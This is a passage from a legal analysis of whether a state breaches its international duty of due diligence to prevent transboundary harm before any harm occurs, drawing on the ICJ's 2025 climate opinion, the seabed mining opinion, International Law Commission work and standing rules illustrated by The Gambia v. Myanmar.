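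In the chemical plant example, the wrongful act is therefore the inspectorate's failure, not the leak, and that failure is complete before anything enters the river. However, the Court said only that a failure to act "may" be wrongful, so a later court would still have to decide whether the measures were inadequate. Only one of the two precedents the Court cited for judging a regulator's conduct supports the conduct reading. Paragraph 197 of *Pulp Mills* does not make harm a condition of breach, but the 1980 judgment on the American embassy in Tehran concerned an embassy that militants had already seized.

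Paragraph 444 is harder to reconcile with the split reading. The Court's examples of wrongful acts under customary law there include failing to regulate emissions under the duty of due diligence and failing to conduct an environmental impact assessment. In 2015, the Court had found that Costa Rica breached its duty to conduct such an assessment, even though no harm had been proven. The Court attached no extra condition to the failure to regulate in paragraph 444.

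The opinion also gives an example from treaty law, the Paris Agreement's requirement that parties submit national climate plans. As Harrison explains, the Court held that compliance depends on the plan's contents as well as its submission. The Court added in paragraph 446 that a competent court could order a state with an inadequate plan to adopt a better one. A court could find that breach by reading the plan. The Paris Agreement has its own standards for these plans, however, so the example shows that courts can apply the conduct reading, but it doesn't establish that customary law requires it.

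### Does paragraph 433 remove the harm condition?

Supporters of the conduct reading most readily quote a sentence from paragraph 433, where the Court said that causing damage is not a requirement for responsibility "as such". A state is responsible for a wrongful act attributable to it "whether the act causes harm or not". The causal link matters later, when a court decides on reparation.

Brunnée regards this as decisive. She writes that causing harm is not an element of the duty, which is to prevent harm, and that the Court "could not have been more explicit" about this. Her view has become firmer since 2015, when she doubted whether the judges shared her understanding of the duty. To show how explicit the Court was, however, she joins two quotations from the opinion into a sentence the Court never wrote. The first, from paragraph 427, is that a state's failure to take appropriate action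 may be a wrongful act. The second, from paragraph 433, is that this is so whether or not the act causes harm.

The gap matters because paragraph 433 is about responsibility in general. It matches the International Law Commission's commentary to Article 2, under which the content of each obligation determines whether a breach requires damage. Someone who favours the event reading can accept that paragraph in full. In their view, as in Ago's, no wrongful act exists until the event occurs, so the Court's statement about wrongful acts does not apply before then.

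Under paragraph 433, therefore, whether a breach requires harm depends on the obligation in question. If the opinion removes that requirement from the duty to prevent harm, it does so in paragraph 409, where the Court described the duty and defined its breach as a lack of due diligence. Brunnée's combined sentence is a fair inference from the two passages together, but it relies more on paragraph 409 than on either paragraph she quotes.

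In paragraph 445, the Court held that a state in breach must stop its wrongful conduct and, where appropriate, promise not to repeat it, "irrespective of the existence of harm". This phrase goes further than paragraph 433, which concerned whether an act causes harm, because it allows for a breach when there is no harm at all. On the split reading, the Court could have had only procedural breaches in mind, but that is hard to accept because it had named a failure to regulate as a wrongful act one paragraph earlier.

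Harm still matters under the opinion, because a state that wants reparation must prove damage and a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the breach and that damage. The Court rejected the argument that nobody could ever prove such a link for climate change, and the argument that courts should presume one. A claimant must show first that climate change contributed to a particular event or trend, which science can often establish, and then how far the damage is attributable to a particular state or group of states.

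The same standard would apply if the tank burst. The neighbour would have to link its waterworks' repair bill to the missing inspections. The state of origin could not escape all liability merely by pointing to another cause, such as a flood that weakened the tank. If the tank held, there would be no repair bill, but on the Court's account the neighbour could still ask the state of origin to end a continuing failure of supervision.

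### Harm that had already happened

The opinion is not binding and concerns only the environment, but neither fact weakens it much as evidence about the chemical plant. The judges were unanimous, and paragraph 409 concerns significant harm to "the environment, including to the climate system", a phrase that plainly covers a poisoned river. Ridings (2025), in *Due Diligence in International Law*, found a fairly high degree of alignment between the opinion and many of the written statements to the Court, so the judges did not invent the reasoning. The limit to the environment matters more for other kinds of danger, where a claimant would need a reason to extend the rule.

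A better objection is that the Court never had to consider carelessness that had not caused harm. In paragraph 278 it accepted that the accumulation of greenhouse gases "is causing significant harm". If breach requires an event, that event had already occurred when the Court was asked for its opinion. The General Assembly's second question was also about states that had caused significant harm. The Court saw no need to reformulate the question, and kept the reference to harm in the heading of its answer.

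*Bosnian Genocide* strengthens this objection. To find a breach in that case, the Court required that genocide had occurred, but not that Serbia's inaction had caused it. One can read the climate opinion the same way. On that reading, the harm exists, and each careless state is in breach without proof that its carelessness made the difference. Paragraph 433, with its emphasis on causation, would then restate the 2007 position.

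But the judges answered a wider question than the one they were asked. In paragraph 405 they read the General Assembly's question as being about states that had breached any of their obligations to protect the climate. Their formal conclusion follows that reading and treats a breach of any of those obligations as a wrongful act. It mentions injury and a causal link only as requirements for reparation. In paragraph 430 they discussed how hard it can be to determine whether a state's breach "has caused significant harm", which suggests that they thought a breach could exist without harm.

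The end of paragraph 429 is the hardest passage to reconcile with the conduct reading. The Court said there that emitting greenhouse gases is not what makes a state's conduct wrongful. The wrong lies in conduct "causing significant harm to the climate system" that also breaches the state's obligations. Taken literally, this requires both a breach and harm caused by the state's conduct, so the conduct reading and the approach of 2007 would both be wrong.

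The sentence is more likely a loose summary than a literal definition of the wrongful act. The Court introduced it as a reminder of what it had said in paragraph 427, which defines the wrongful act as a breach of obligations and does not mention causing harm. The sentence also closes a discussion of how to trace damage to the states that contributed to it, so harm was already the subject. And it would contradict paragraph 433 if it were a definition. A government defending itself would still quote it, however.

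The Court also left open when breaches of climate obligations occur. In paragraph 423 of the United Nations text, it noted that some participants had relied on Article 14 of the Articles on State Responsibility to determine this, but it replied that the timing of a breach depends on the facts of each case and was outside the scope of the opinion. The Court therefore knew of the Article 14 argument and chose not to explain how the article applies to the duty to prevent harm. It also did not disown what it had said about Article 14(3) in 2007. A court that wanted to keep the event reading could say that the 2025 opinion described the duty and left the date of its breach to Article 14(3).

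That argument is possible but strained. Under paragraph 409, a state that fails to exercise due diligence "commits" a wrongful act, and on this argument it would do so only at some later date, which might never come. The more natural interpretation is that the Court defined the duty as one to take care, so Article 14(3), which concerns duties to prevent an event, does not apply. That interpretation will remain an inference until a court applies it to a careless state whose neighbour has suffered no damage.

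Commentators have so far criticised other aspects of the opinion rather than defending the event reading. Brunnée cites Daniel Bodansky and Susan Biniaz, who worry about the opinion's effect on diplomatic problem-solving in climate negotiations. Harrison remarks that the judges turned non-binding conference decisions into binding commitments and seemed to ignore how political the negotiations had been. The main authorities for the event reading remain Ago, Article 14(3) and the Court's own judgments of 2007 and 2015.

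### The law of the sea tribunal in 2024

Fourteen months before the Court's opinion, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea gave its own climate opinion at the request of a commission of small island states. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires states to take all necessary measures to prevent, reduce and control pollution of the marine environment, and the tribunal interpreted this as an obligation of due diligence.

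The Court drew heavily on the tribunal's account of what due diligence requires. A state must set up a national system of laws, administrative procedures and enforcement, and must be vigilant enough to make the system work. Voigt highlights in Verfassungsblog the tribunal's warning that due diligence does not depend largely on a state's own discretion and can be highly demanding. Before any harm occurs, outsiders can check whether a state has such a system and whether anyone enforces it.

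However, the island states had asked only what the obligations were, not what follows from a breach. The tribunal did not have to decide whether a careless state is in breach if the sea is not harmed. Its opinion supports the conduct reading mainly through its description of the duty.

The Convention's definition of pollution offers some further help, because it includes the introduction of substances that are likely to have harmful effects as well as those that have already had them. Even if a state breached its duty only when pollution occurred, the breach could therefore come before the harm, when somebody discharged a dangerous substance into the sea. This definition would not help the neighbour of the chemical plant in year 2, because nothing has leaked from the cracked tank. The neighbour would still need the conduct reading.

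### The International Law Commission takes up due diligence

The International Law Commission could give a more general answer. It added due diligence to its programme of work on 30 May 2025, eight weeks before the Court's opinion, and appointed Ridings as Special Rapporteur. The General Assembly took note of that decision in December, according to the United Nations' *Due diligence in international law*.

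In September 2025 Ridings repeated the Court's conclusion from paragraph 409 of the climate opinion to legal advisers at the Council of Europe, and said that failure to meet the standard of due diligence violates international law even though it is only a "standard of conduct". She then listed six problems that the climate opinions had left open, but did not include whether a breach requires harm. She may have considered the point settled, though a short talk is weak evidence of that.

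One of her six problems was whether due diligence brings fault back into the law of responsibility "through the back door". The Articles on State Responsibility leave the question of fault to each primary rule, so a rule that makes breach depend on whether officials were careless is consistent with them.

Another problem on Ridings's list, whether due diligence is an obligation in itself, bears more directly on the timing of a breach. Voigt concludes that it is always the standard for some other obligation. Ridings thinks the Court left the question open, and she points to the many governments whose statements on cyberspace treat the formula from *Corfu Channel* as a duty in its own right.

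If Voigt is right, each obligation can have its own rule about when a state breaches it. A state could breach the duty to prevent genocide only if genocide occurs, but breach the duty to prevent environmental harm before any harm occurs. The Court's statements of 2007 and 2025 would then be consistent. If due diligence is a single duty that applies in every field, the two statements are much harder to reconcile.

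Ridings's first report to the Commission, dated 4 March 2026, does not make that choice. It reviews material on due diligence from the late nineteenth century onwards and identifies questions for later reports, according to her own summary in *International Law Commission*. The Commission discussed the report in the second part of its 2026 session, which Fedorov describes in *The 77th Session of the International Law Commission* as devoted to due diligence and to compensation.

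The report describes a puzzle in that due diligence seems to be about results, since its purpose is to prevent harm, but lawyers apply it as a standard of conduct. The Court had made a similar point in paragraph 175 of its opinion, saying that the line between obligations of conduct and obligations of result is not impermeable and that some obligations have features of both.

On 6 July 2026, Commission member Mario Oyarzábal argued in *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence* that the paradox disappears once the primary rule establishes what conduct due diligence requires in a given context. Carrying out that conduct is then the result the state must achieve, and a court that asks whether the state met the standard answers both questions at once.

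If due care requires the state of origin to inspect every chemical tank within a year, then on Oyarzábal's account the inspection is the result that the state owes. A state that hasn't inspected a tank by the end of the year has failed to produce that result, whatever happens to the tank. Oyarzábal did not discuss breaches without harm, but his account leads naturally to the conduct reading.

Oyarzábal's answer works best when the primary rule is that specific, and in such cases even Ago did not require an event. A general duty to use all available means leaves the choice of means to the state, so it looks more like the duties for which Ago did require an event. Oyarzábal's answer applies to such a duty only if a court can say what care required on the facts, for example that any competent official who knew of the crack would have ordered a repair. A court could probably say that about year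 2, but it would be harder for year 1, when the state might have relied on some other safeguard.

Oyarzábal also wanted the Commission to separate three concepts that lawyers often confuse. The no-harm rule, under which a state must not allow harmful activities on its territory, would be the broad foundation. The prevention principle would be the form that rule takes in environmental law, and due diligence would be the standard for judging compliance with the principle. Under this scheme, a breach of the broad rule could still require harm while a breach of the prevention principle would not, much as Brunnée had proposed in 2015 when she distinguished a duty not to cause harm from a duty to take preventive steps. Oyarzábal did not say whether he intended this.

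He also warned the Commission against treating environmental law, which has the most detailed practice on due diligence, as a template for other fields without first comparing them. This warning affects how far the climate opinion can be extended. The International Law Association, a private body of lawyers, had attempted a general study of due diligence but, by his account, stopped because it lacked a workable method. He reported that many, if not all, of the members who had spoken before him wanted the Commission to say more about how due diligence relates to state responsibility. He agreed with Ridings that it was too early to classify due diligence as a primary obligation or as part of the law of responsibility.

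States were next to comment on the Commission's work, in the Sixth Committee. The United Nations' *Sixth Committee (Legal)* lists the Commission's 2025 and 2026 reports together on the committee's agenda, and Ridings gives 26 October 2026 as the starting date for discussion of her first report. States' comments carry particular weight because they can be evidence of customary law.

For her second report, Ridings has asked states for examples of their practice. The most useful example would be a protest in which one government told another, before any damage had occurred, that its poor supervision was already a breach. Ago's case for the event reading relied on the absence of such protests.

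## How can supervision be judged inadequate before anything has gone wrong?

A government that complains about its neighbour's supervision before any damage has occurred must show what the neighbour did wrong without using damage as evidence. It would have to prove that the activity carries a risk of significant harm, that the state of origin knew or should have known of the risk, and that a reasonable government with the same means would have taken some step that the state of origin did not. On the conduct reading, proving these three points is enough to establish a breach.

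The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) cover the period before any harm occurs. In its commentary to Article 3, the Commission wrote that the conduct of the state of origin determines whether it has complied with its obligation. Under the commentary to Article 1, a state likely to be affected can demand compliance even though the dangerous activity is lawful, but it cannot veto the activity. If the state of origin neglects prevention, the activity remains lawful, but the state may be responsible for the neglect. In these passages, the Commission did not expressly discuss neglect that leads to no accident, but a demand for preventive measures makes most sense before an accident.

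### What a court would examine

In its 2025 climate opinion, the International Court of Justice set out the main factors that determine what due diligence requires (paragraphs 275 and 280 to 292 of the United Nations text). Most of them concern things that outsiders can examine before any damage occurs.

One factor is what the state of origin knew or should have known. The International Law Commission judged risk objectively, by what a properly informed observer would have seen at the time. An accident does not prove that there was a risk, because it may have been unforeseeable, and a risk can exist even if the people running the plant are unaware of it. States must also continually look for dangerous activities. The Commission's example was a safe reservoir that an earthquake makes dangerous. The duty of prevention then applies to the reservoir's continued operation, as it does when new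 research reveals a weakness in an old structure. The Commission's approach covers the cracked tank better than the 2015 judgment does, because the Court's three steps in that judgment applied only to planned activities.

Oyarzábal connects "ought to have known" with the vigilance that lawyers have long expected of a good government, and notes that a state should know more as technology improves. In year 1, when nobody inspects the plant, the neighbour could show that tanks of the same age and design had cracked elsewhere, and that any competent inspectorate would therefore have checked this one.

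The state also needs a regulatory system, with laws, administrative procedures and a means of enforcement. Article 5 of the Prevention Articles obliges governments to set up a suitable framework and apply it, but not to run private plants themselves. Under Article 6, that framework must require a permit for any activity that carries a risk of significant transboundary harm, including activities that began before the state accepted the rules. If an operator breaks the terms of its permit, the state must take action, and withdraw the permit if necessary.

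A claimant can find some gaps in a regulatory system by reading the legislation. In the *Alabama* arbitration, Britain defined due diligence as the care that governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs. The arbitrators thought that this overlooked a neutral state's obligation to amend inadequate laws. The Commission also cites the pollution of the Rhine by the Swiss company Sandoz in 1986, after which Switzerland acknowledged a lack of due diligence in regulating its pharmaceutical industry. Although this admission came after the harm, Switzerland's neighbours might have noticed the regulatory failure beforehand.

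The Court also requires states to be vigilant in enforcing their laws. Useful evidence would include the number of inspectors, the dates of their visits and what officials did with the reports. In year 2, the neighbour's best evidence is a report of the crack that was not followed by a repair order. The neighbour may have trouble obtaining that report. A court might let a neighbour without access to inspection records rely on circumstantial evidence, as Britain did in *Corfu Channel*, but the court would still need some facts from which to draw inferences.

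Current technical standards help a court decide how much care was due. In paragraph 287 the Court accepted both binding rules and non-binding ones, such as recommended technical norms and practices. If engineers generally recommend testing chemical tanks every five years and the state of origin requires no tests at all, the neighbour can easily argue that supervision is inadequate. A precaution that was adequate when the state licensed the plant may be inadequate ten years later. The Court expects states to use readily available technology that would deal with a risk, although whether a particular state can afford it may be crucial.

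Scientific information also affects the standard. Every state must take more care if generally recognised evidence shows that harm is highly probable. A state that lacks the information to assess a risk must actively look for that information. The Court made an allowance for states that cannot obtain scientific information or act on it, for instance because they lack resources. A state whose inspectorate could have tested the tank but chose not to would not benefit from that allowance.

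The Court also treated a state's means as a key factor. It expects more of developed states, and more of any state as its economy grows, but it looks at each state's circumstances rather than only at whether the state is developed or developing. Limited means cannot justify undue delay or a general exemption from the duty. The Commission likewise expects even a poorly resourced government to monitor hazardous activities on its territory. For example, a state with three inspectors may be unable to visit every plant each year, but it can send them to the most dangerous ones.

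The Court did not assign weights to these factors. It admitted in paragraph 300 that applying them may be complex, but still called for an objective decision on whether there is a risk and what diligence requires.

### Likely accidents and unlikely disasters

The size of the risk determines both whether a state has a duty of prevention and how much care it must take. Article 2 of the Prevention Articles defines the relevant risk as including a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm. Significant harm is more than detectable, but need not be serious or substantial. The International Law Commission excluded a very low probability of merely significant harm, because otherwise states would owe duties for almost every activity. Article 1 also limits the Articles to harm that an activity causes through its physical consequences. A store of weapons is covered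 because it might explode, but a state's monetary policy is not, even if it severely harms neighbouring states.

The table compares three imaginary plants. It assumes that the chance of an accident is the same every year, whatever happened the year before.

| | Yearly chance of an accident | Damage from one accident | Average loss per year | Chance of at least one accident in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
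| Leaky plant | 20% | $50 million | $10 million | About 99% |
| High-stakes plant | 0.1% | $100 billion | $100 million | About 2% |
| Low-risk plant | 0.1% | $50 million | $50,000 | About 2% |

The low-risk plant probably falls outside the definition, while the other two probably fall within it. A 20 per cent chance is arguably not a "high" probability, but the Commission gave no figures, and it used the word "includes" to show that it had a spectrum of risks in mind.

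If the chance of an accident is multiplied by the damage it would cause, the high-stakes plant is ten times as dangerous as the leaky one. International law refers to both factors but does not require multiplying them. The Commission referred to the "combined effect" of probability and magnitude, a phrase from the UN Economic Commission for Europe's 1990 code on accidental pollution of rivers and lakes. In paragraph 275 of the climate opinion, the Court adopted a similar formula from the law of the sea tribunal. Neither the Commission nor the Court explained how to combine the two factors.

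The lack of a formula matters when a state argues that a safeguard costs too much. Suppose one costs $20 million a year and halves the chance of an accident. It would prevent an average loss of $5 million a year at the leaky plant and $50 million at the high-stakes one, so strictly comparing costs with benefits would justify it only at the high-stakes plant. A court would probably also demand more care there, because the Commission expects a much higher standard for activities that could cause a rare disaster. But the court would have no rule for deciding whether $20 million a year is a reasonable price.

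There are good reasons not to rely on the multiplication alone. Measuring the high-stakes plant's risk would take thousands of years of observation, so the 0.1 per cent is only an estimate. If the true figure is 0.01 per cent, the plant's average loss is no greater than the leaky plant's. The average also doesn't show whether a loss can be repaired. The owner of the leaky plant may be able to pay $50 million, but few companies or states could pay $100 billion. The Commission preferred prevention partly because compensation often cannot restore what existed before an accident.

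The Institute of International Law's *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Environment of Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2025), a resolution by a private association of international lawyers, uses the same definition of risk. It covers the high seas, the deep seabed and the atmosphere outside national airspace, and expressly includes long-term impacts. Its list of factors for due diligence is almost the same as the Court's. Article 6 goes further than the 2015 judgment on the duty to warn, because a state must notify others whenever it becomes aware of a risk from an existing activity, even if it never made an assessment. That would cover a crack that officials discovered in year 2, if the tank threatened the high seas rather than a neighbour's river. Article 7 allows any state to invoke a breach and does not mention damage.

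Two years earlier, Brunnée and Schrijver (2023), who led the project, wrote in their interim report, *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Global Commons*, that the obligations do not presuppose actual harm, because they arise from the risk of it. They acknowledged that the International Court of Justice did not appear to treat a procedural failure without harm as a breach of the harm prevention rule. The resolution does not bind states, and the Institute wanted it to develop the law as well as clarify it, so it is better evidence of what specialists think than of what governments have accepted.

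### Nauru and the deep-sea miners

A 2011 advisory opinion on deep-sea mining also dealt with the supervision of private companies. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a company may mine the seabed beyond national jurisdiction only if a state sponsors it. The International Seabed Authority approves and controls the work. In April 2008 two companies, one sponsored by Nauru and the other by Tonga, applied to explore areas reserved for the Authority and developing countries.

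Nauru, a small Pacific island state, lacked the money and technology to mine the seabed itself. It had agreed to sponsor its company on the assumption that it could limit its own liability, and it worried that without such a limit it could lose more than it had. In March 2010 it proposed that the Authority ask the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea what a sponsor would be liable for. The Authority's council instead asked three more general questions, which the Chamber answered in *Responsibilities and obligations of States with respect to activities in the Area* (2011).

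The Chamber held that a sponsoring state must do its utmost to make the contractor follow the rules, but does not guarantee that it will. It would be unreasonable to hold the state liable for every violation by a private company, but unsatisfactory to excuse the state just because the company's conduct is not its own. Riskier activities require more care. Exploring for minerals is generally riskier than prospecting, and extracting them is riskier still. Sponsors also have direct obligations, such as helping the Authority control the work and making compensation available through their own courts. Meeting these obligations is relevant to whether a state has exercised due diligence.

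A sponsoring state cannot discharge its duty by signing a contract with the company alone. It must pass laws and take administrative measures, which may include active supervision, and keep both up to date. The Chamber objected that a contract would give only the company rights against the sponsor, and that other states might never see the contract and would find it hard to verify that the sponsor had done its duty. This reasoning assumes that outsiders should be able to judge a state's supervision from public documents, which they can do before anything goes wrong.

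In paragraph 219, which bears most directly on the timing of a breach, the Chamber said that the sponsor's laws and administrative measures should be in force for as long as the company has a contract with the Authority. It called them necessary for due diligence. A sponsor without such laws is therefore failing in its duty even if the company behaves perfectly and the sea is unharmed.

The Chamber held developing states to the same general duty as developed ones. It feared that companies from rich countries would otherwise set up subsidiaries in poorer countries to avoid strict regulation, creating sponsors "of convenience". This is in some tension with the 2025 climate opinion, in which a state's means affect the whole standard of care. The difference comes partly from the seabed treaty, which made no general allowance for developing sponsors. But the Chamber's concern also applies to chemical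 plants, because dangerous firms have a reason to move to a poor state if it owes its neighbours much less care.

### Acting on plausible warnings

The Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea did allow for different capabilities when it discussed precaution. The Authority's regulations required sponsors to apply the precautionary approach in Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration. Under that principle, where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. States apply it according to their capabilities, so developed states may have to do more. In paragraph 131 the Chamber held that precaution is also part of a sponsor's general duty of due diligence, even where the regulations do not apply. A sponsor fails in that duty if it disregards "plausible indications of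 potential risks".

The International Court of Justice agreed in paragraph 294 of its climate opinion and applied the same approach to the general duty to prevent significant environmental harm. Under both opinions, a state that disregards the warning fails to exercise due diligence, and neither opinion makes that failure depend on whether the warning later proves correct.

Precaution reduces how much a claimant has to prove about the danger, but it does not shift the burden of proof to the other state. The Court refused to shift it in *Pulp Mills*. The neighbouring state would still have to prove that there were plausible warnings about the chemical plant and that officials ignored them. Reports of cracks in similar tanks would probably count as plausible warnings, but a general fear of chemicals would not.

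### Damage under the treaty and under custom

Nauru was most concerned about liability. Article 139(2) of the Convention imposes liability for "damage caused by" a state's failure to carry out its responsibilities. The Chamber concluded that a sponsor is liable under the treaty only if it failed in its duty, damage occurred, and the claimant proves that the failure caused the damage. A sponsor that has met its duty is not liable, even if its contractor cannot pay for all the damage. The Chamber recognised that this could leave victims without full compensation, and suggested that the Authority consider setting up a trust fund.

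In paragraph 178 the Chamber described the treaty's requirement of damage as an exception to customary law, under which a state may be liable even if its failure to meet its obligations causes no material damage. It cited *Rainbow Warrior* and the commentary to Article 2 of the Articles on State Responsibility. In paragraph 210 it applied the customary rule to sponsoring states. Their failures are covered even when no material damage results, because customary law "does not make damage a requirement for the liability of States".

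This is good evidence for the conduct reading. Fourteen years before the climate opinion, the Chamber classed the main duty of states that supervise private companies as one of due diligence, then applied the general rule to those states. French (2011), in *From the Depths*, considered the Chamber's opinion relevant beyond the seabed, to environmental law and general international law.

Supporters of the event reading can point out that the Chamber's two authorities do not establish a rule for every duty. *Rainbow Warrior* concerned a precise promise about two prisoners, and under the commentary to Article 2, whether a breach requires damage depends on the obligation. The Chamber also did not consider Article 14(3) when it discussed damage. Supporters could also argue that the relevant event is the contractor's violation of the mining rules, which may happen without any damage to the sea.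 But that argument is hard to reconcile with paragraph 219, because a sponsor that has passed no laws has already failed to exercise due diligence, whatever its contractor does.

### Vague standards and unfair accusations

A duty that states can breach without causing harm gives governments more grounds to accuse one another. A government could accuse a commercial rival of lax supervision to hold back the rival's industry. Calle y Calle had a similar concern in 1978, when he feared that powerful states would exploit minor failures by weak ones. The rival might not know in advance what it had to do to avoid the accusation. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea conceded that due diligence is not easy to describe precisely, and Oyarzábal calls reasonableness a "crucial but indeterminate element". He wants the International Law Commission to give states clearer guidance without making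 the standard rigid, but the Commission lists no drafting committee reports on the topic.

Waiting for harm would not make the standard any clearer. On the event reading, a court still has to decide after an accident whether the state took reasonable care. It would use the same factors, and it may also judge the earlier risk by what happened later. Harm does help in practice, because a burst tank shows investigators where to look. Without an accident, the claimant has to find the weak point itself. Requiring harm also reduces the number of complaints, but it excludes justified complaints as well as unfair ones.

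A careful state can cite its compliance with published standards in its defence. In paragraph 314 of the climate opinion (United Nations text), the Court said that full compliance in good faith with the climate treaties suggests that a state is also substantially meeting its customary duties. A state that follows recognised rules on chemical storage could make a similar argument. In paragraph 315, the Court placed the "full burden" of demonstrating compliance on a state that has not joined the climate treaties and does not cooperate in an equivalent way. This departs significantly from the usual burden of proof, but it depends on detailed treaty rules, which do not exist for many dangerous activities.

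Courts can also defer to reasonable regulators. The Chamber refused to tell sponsoring states which measures to adopt, because policy choices belong to the state. It required only that the measures be "reasonably appropriate" and not arbitrary, and that the state consider the relevant options objectively and in good faith. It added that a sponsoring state's failure to act reasonably may be challenged before the Chamber, and did not say that the challenger must wait for damage. Under a similar test, a state that chose double-walled tanks over yearly inspections, and could explain why, would probably win. A state whose officials filed away the report of the crack would have no comparable explanation.

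Because the claimant normally also has the burden of proof, few states that have made a serious effort should fail a conduct test, but some that supervise poorly will pass it. In *Pulp Mills*, the Court accepted an assessment of alternative sites that Vinuesa thought rested on a single page. A claimant is most likely to succeed when there is no law, no inspector or no response to a known defect. If engineers disagree about whether to inspect a tank every year or every three years, the state of origin can probably choose the longer interval.

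This is a serious limitation for the high-stakes plant, where the dispute will probably be about a small probability that nobody can measure well. The Court called the standard for protecting the climate stringent, but it had first found that the nature of the risk was "indisputably established". Experts agree less about some other possible disasters, including those that advanced AI might cause. Where they disagree, a state may not ignore plausible warnings under the precautionary approach, but it has considerable freedom to choose its safeguards.

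## Who can bring a claim before there is damage, and what can they obtain?

By year 2, the neighbouring state may be able to prove that officials ignored a report of the chemical plant's cracked tank, although it has not yet suffered any loss. The law of state responsibility may still let it bring a claim, and several remedies do not depend on loss. Its main difficulty will be finding a court, because an international court can hear a claim against a state only if that state has consented to the court's jurisdiction.

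### Injured without a loss

A state invokes another state's responsibility by making a formal legal claim against it, in or out of court. Under Article 43 of the Articles on State Responsibility, the claimant notifies the other government and may specify what it wants that government to do. Under the Commission's commentary, criticism or protest alone is not enough, so a letter asking for more police outside an embassy, of the kind Ago discussed in 1978, would not count unless the sender presented it as a claim.

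Article 42 of the United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) determines which states can claim as injured. A state is injured if another state breaches a duty owed to it individually. The article does not mention damage. A state of origin owes a duty of notification to the particular states that an accident might affect, so if it does not tell the downstream state about the tank, that state is injured even if the tank never leaks.

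Whether the neighbour can bring a claim over the unrepaired tank depends on when the state of origin breaches its duty to prevent harm. On the conduct reading, the state has already breached the duty because its officials did not take the care it owed the neighbour, and the neighbour is injured in the same sense. On the event reading, there is no breach yet, and Article 42 cannot create one. The neighbour would have to rely on the failure to notify, as it would on the split reading.

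Article 42 is stricter about duties that a state owes to a group of states or to the international community as a whole. A breach of such a duty injures a state only if it specially affects that state or radically changes the position of every other state bound by the duty. The Commission's example of a specially affected state is one whose beaches or fisheries are damaged by pollution of the high seas. Its example of radical change is the breach of a disarmament treaty, under which each party limits its weapons because the others do. A state close to a dangerous activity might argue that exposure to the danger specially affects it, but the beach example involves actual harm, so the state would do better to rely on a duty owed to it individually.

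An injured state also loses its claim under Article 45 if it validly waives the claim, or if its conduct shows that it has accepted that the claim has lapsed. If a neighbour knows that nobody inspects the plant and says nothing for ten years, the state of origin can argue that the neighbour has acquiesced.

### Duties owed to every state

An obligation erga omnes is one that a state owes to the international community as a whole. The International Court of Justice recognised such obligations in 1970 in Barcelona Traction (Belgium v. Spain), and gave examples including the bans on aggression, genocide and slavery. States can create a similar obligation by treaty, called an obligation erga omnes partes, which each party owes to all the others. Under Article 48 of the United Nations articles on state responsibility, a state that is not injured can still invoke a breach. Any state can do so for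 an obligation erga omnes, and any other party to the treaty can do so for an obligation erga omnes partes.

The Court applied Article 48 to the environment in paragraphs 439 to 443 of its climate opinion, *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025). It reasoned that all states have a common interest in protecting global commons such as the atmosphere and the high seas, so states' customary duties to protect the environment from greenhouse gases, in particular the duty to prevent significant transboundary harm, are obligations erga omnes. Any state may invoke a breach of these duties, and any party to a climate treaty may invoke a breach of that treaty's main duties to limit emissions.

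It is less clear whether any state could also complain about the chemical plant. The Court called the duty to prevent harm an obligation erga omnes without limiting this to certain cases. But the sentence is about greenhouse gases, and the Court based it on the common interest in the global commons, which do not include a river shared by two countries. On the narrower and more convincing interpretation, only the downstream state could complain about the tank, but any state could complain if the plant endangered the high seas. The Institute of International Law's 2025 resolution likewise limited its rule on standing to areas beyond national jurisdiction.

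A non-injured state can obtain less than an injured one. Under Article 48(2) it may ask for an end to the breach and for assurances and guarantees that it will not happen again. It may also ask for reparation, but only in the interest of the injured state or of the people the duty protects. The Court repeated these limits in paragraph 443 and added that such a state may not claim reparation for itself. A non-injured state that spends money studying another state's weak supervision therefore cannot recover that money under Article 48.

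### The Gambia's case for the Rohingya

The Gambia has now taken a claim of this kind to judgment. It sued Myanmar under the Genocide Convention in November 2019 over the army's attacks on the Rohingya, a mainly Muslim minority. The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *The Concluding Stage of The Gambia v Myanmar Genocide Case* calls this the first case brought under that treaty by a non-injured state. The International Court of Justice held in *Application of the Genocide Convention* (2022) that any party may invoke a breach of the Convention's collective duties without showing a special interest. The victims did not need to be Gambian, and it did not matter that Bangladesh, which had taken in many refugees, was more directly affected.

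Bangladesh had made a reservation to the Convention's clause on the Court's jurisdiction, and Myanmar argued that this stopped The Gambia from suing too. The Court rejected the objection without having to decide what the reservation meant. A state that is able to bring a case may therefore be able to act even when the state most affected cannot.

In his declaration, Judge ad hoc Kress (2022) questioned whether The Gambia was "non-injured", since a violation of a state's legal rights can be described as a legal injury. The Gambia could sue either way, because it did not need a separate individual interest. But the classification can affect the remedy, because Article 48 restricts what a non-injured state may claim.

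The International Court of Justice ruled on the merits of *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) on 19 November 2026. IIMM's *ICJ*, a page by the UN's investigative body for Myanmar, reports that the Court found that Myanmar had committed genocide in 2017. The Court ordered Myanmar to adopt the laws the Genocide Convention requires, investigate suspects, allow displaced Rohingya to return safely and compensate the victims. Myanmar has two years to report on the restitution it has made and on the amount and form of compensation, which the Court will settle in a later phase.

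In *Reparation for the Rohingya* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Jane Alice Hofbauer and Philipp Janig write that the Court had never before ordered reparation at the request of a state that was not itself injured. The International Law Commission admitted that including this possibility in Article 48 involved some "progressive development", meaning that the rule went beyond existing practice. Hofbauer and Janig found hardly any practice since then, apart arguably from Dutch submissions in an arbitration over the ship *Arctic Sunrise*. The judgment therefore gives this part of Article 48 much firmer support, but it concerned a case in which thousands of people had already died, and it does not allow anyone to claim compensation for harm that has not happened.

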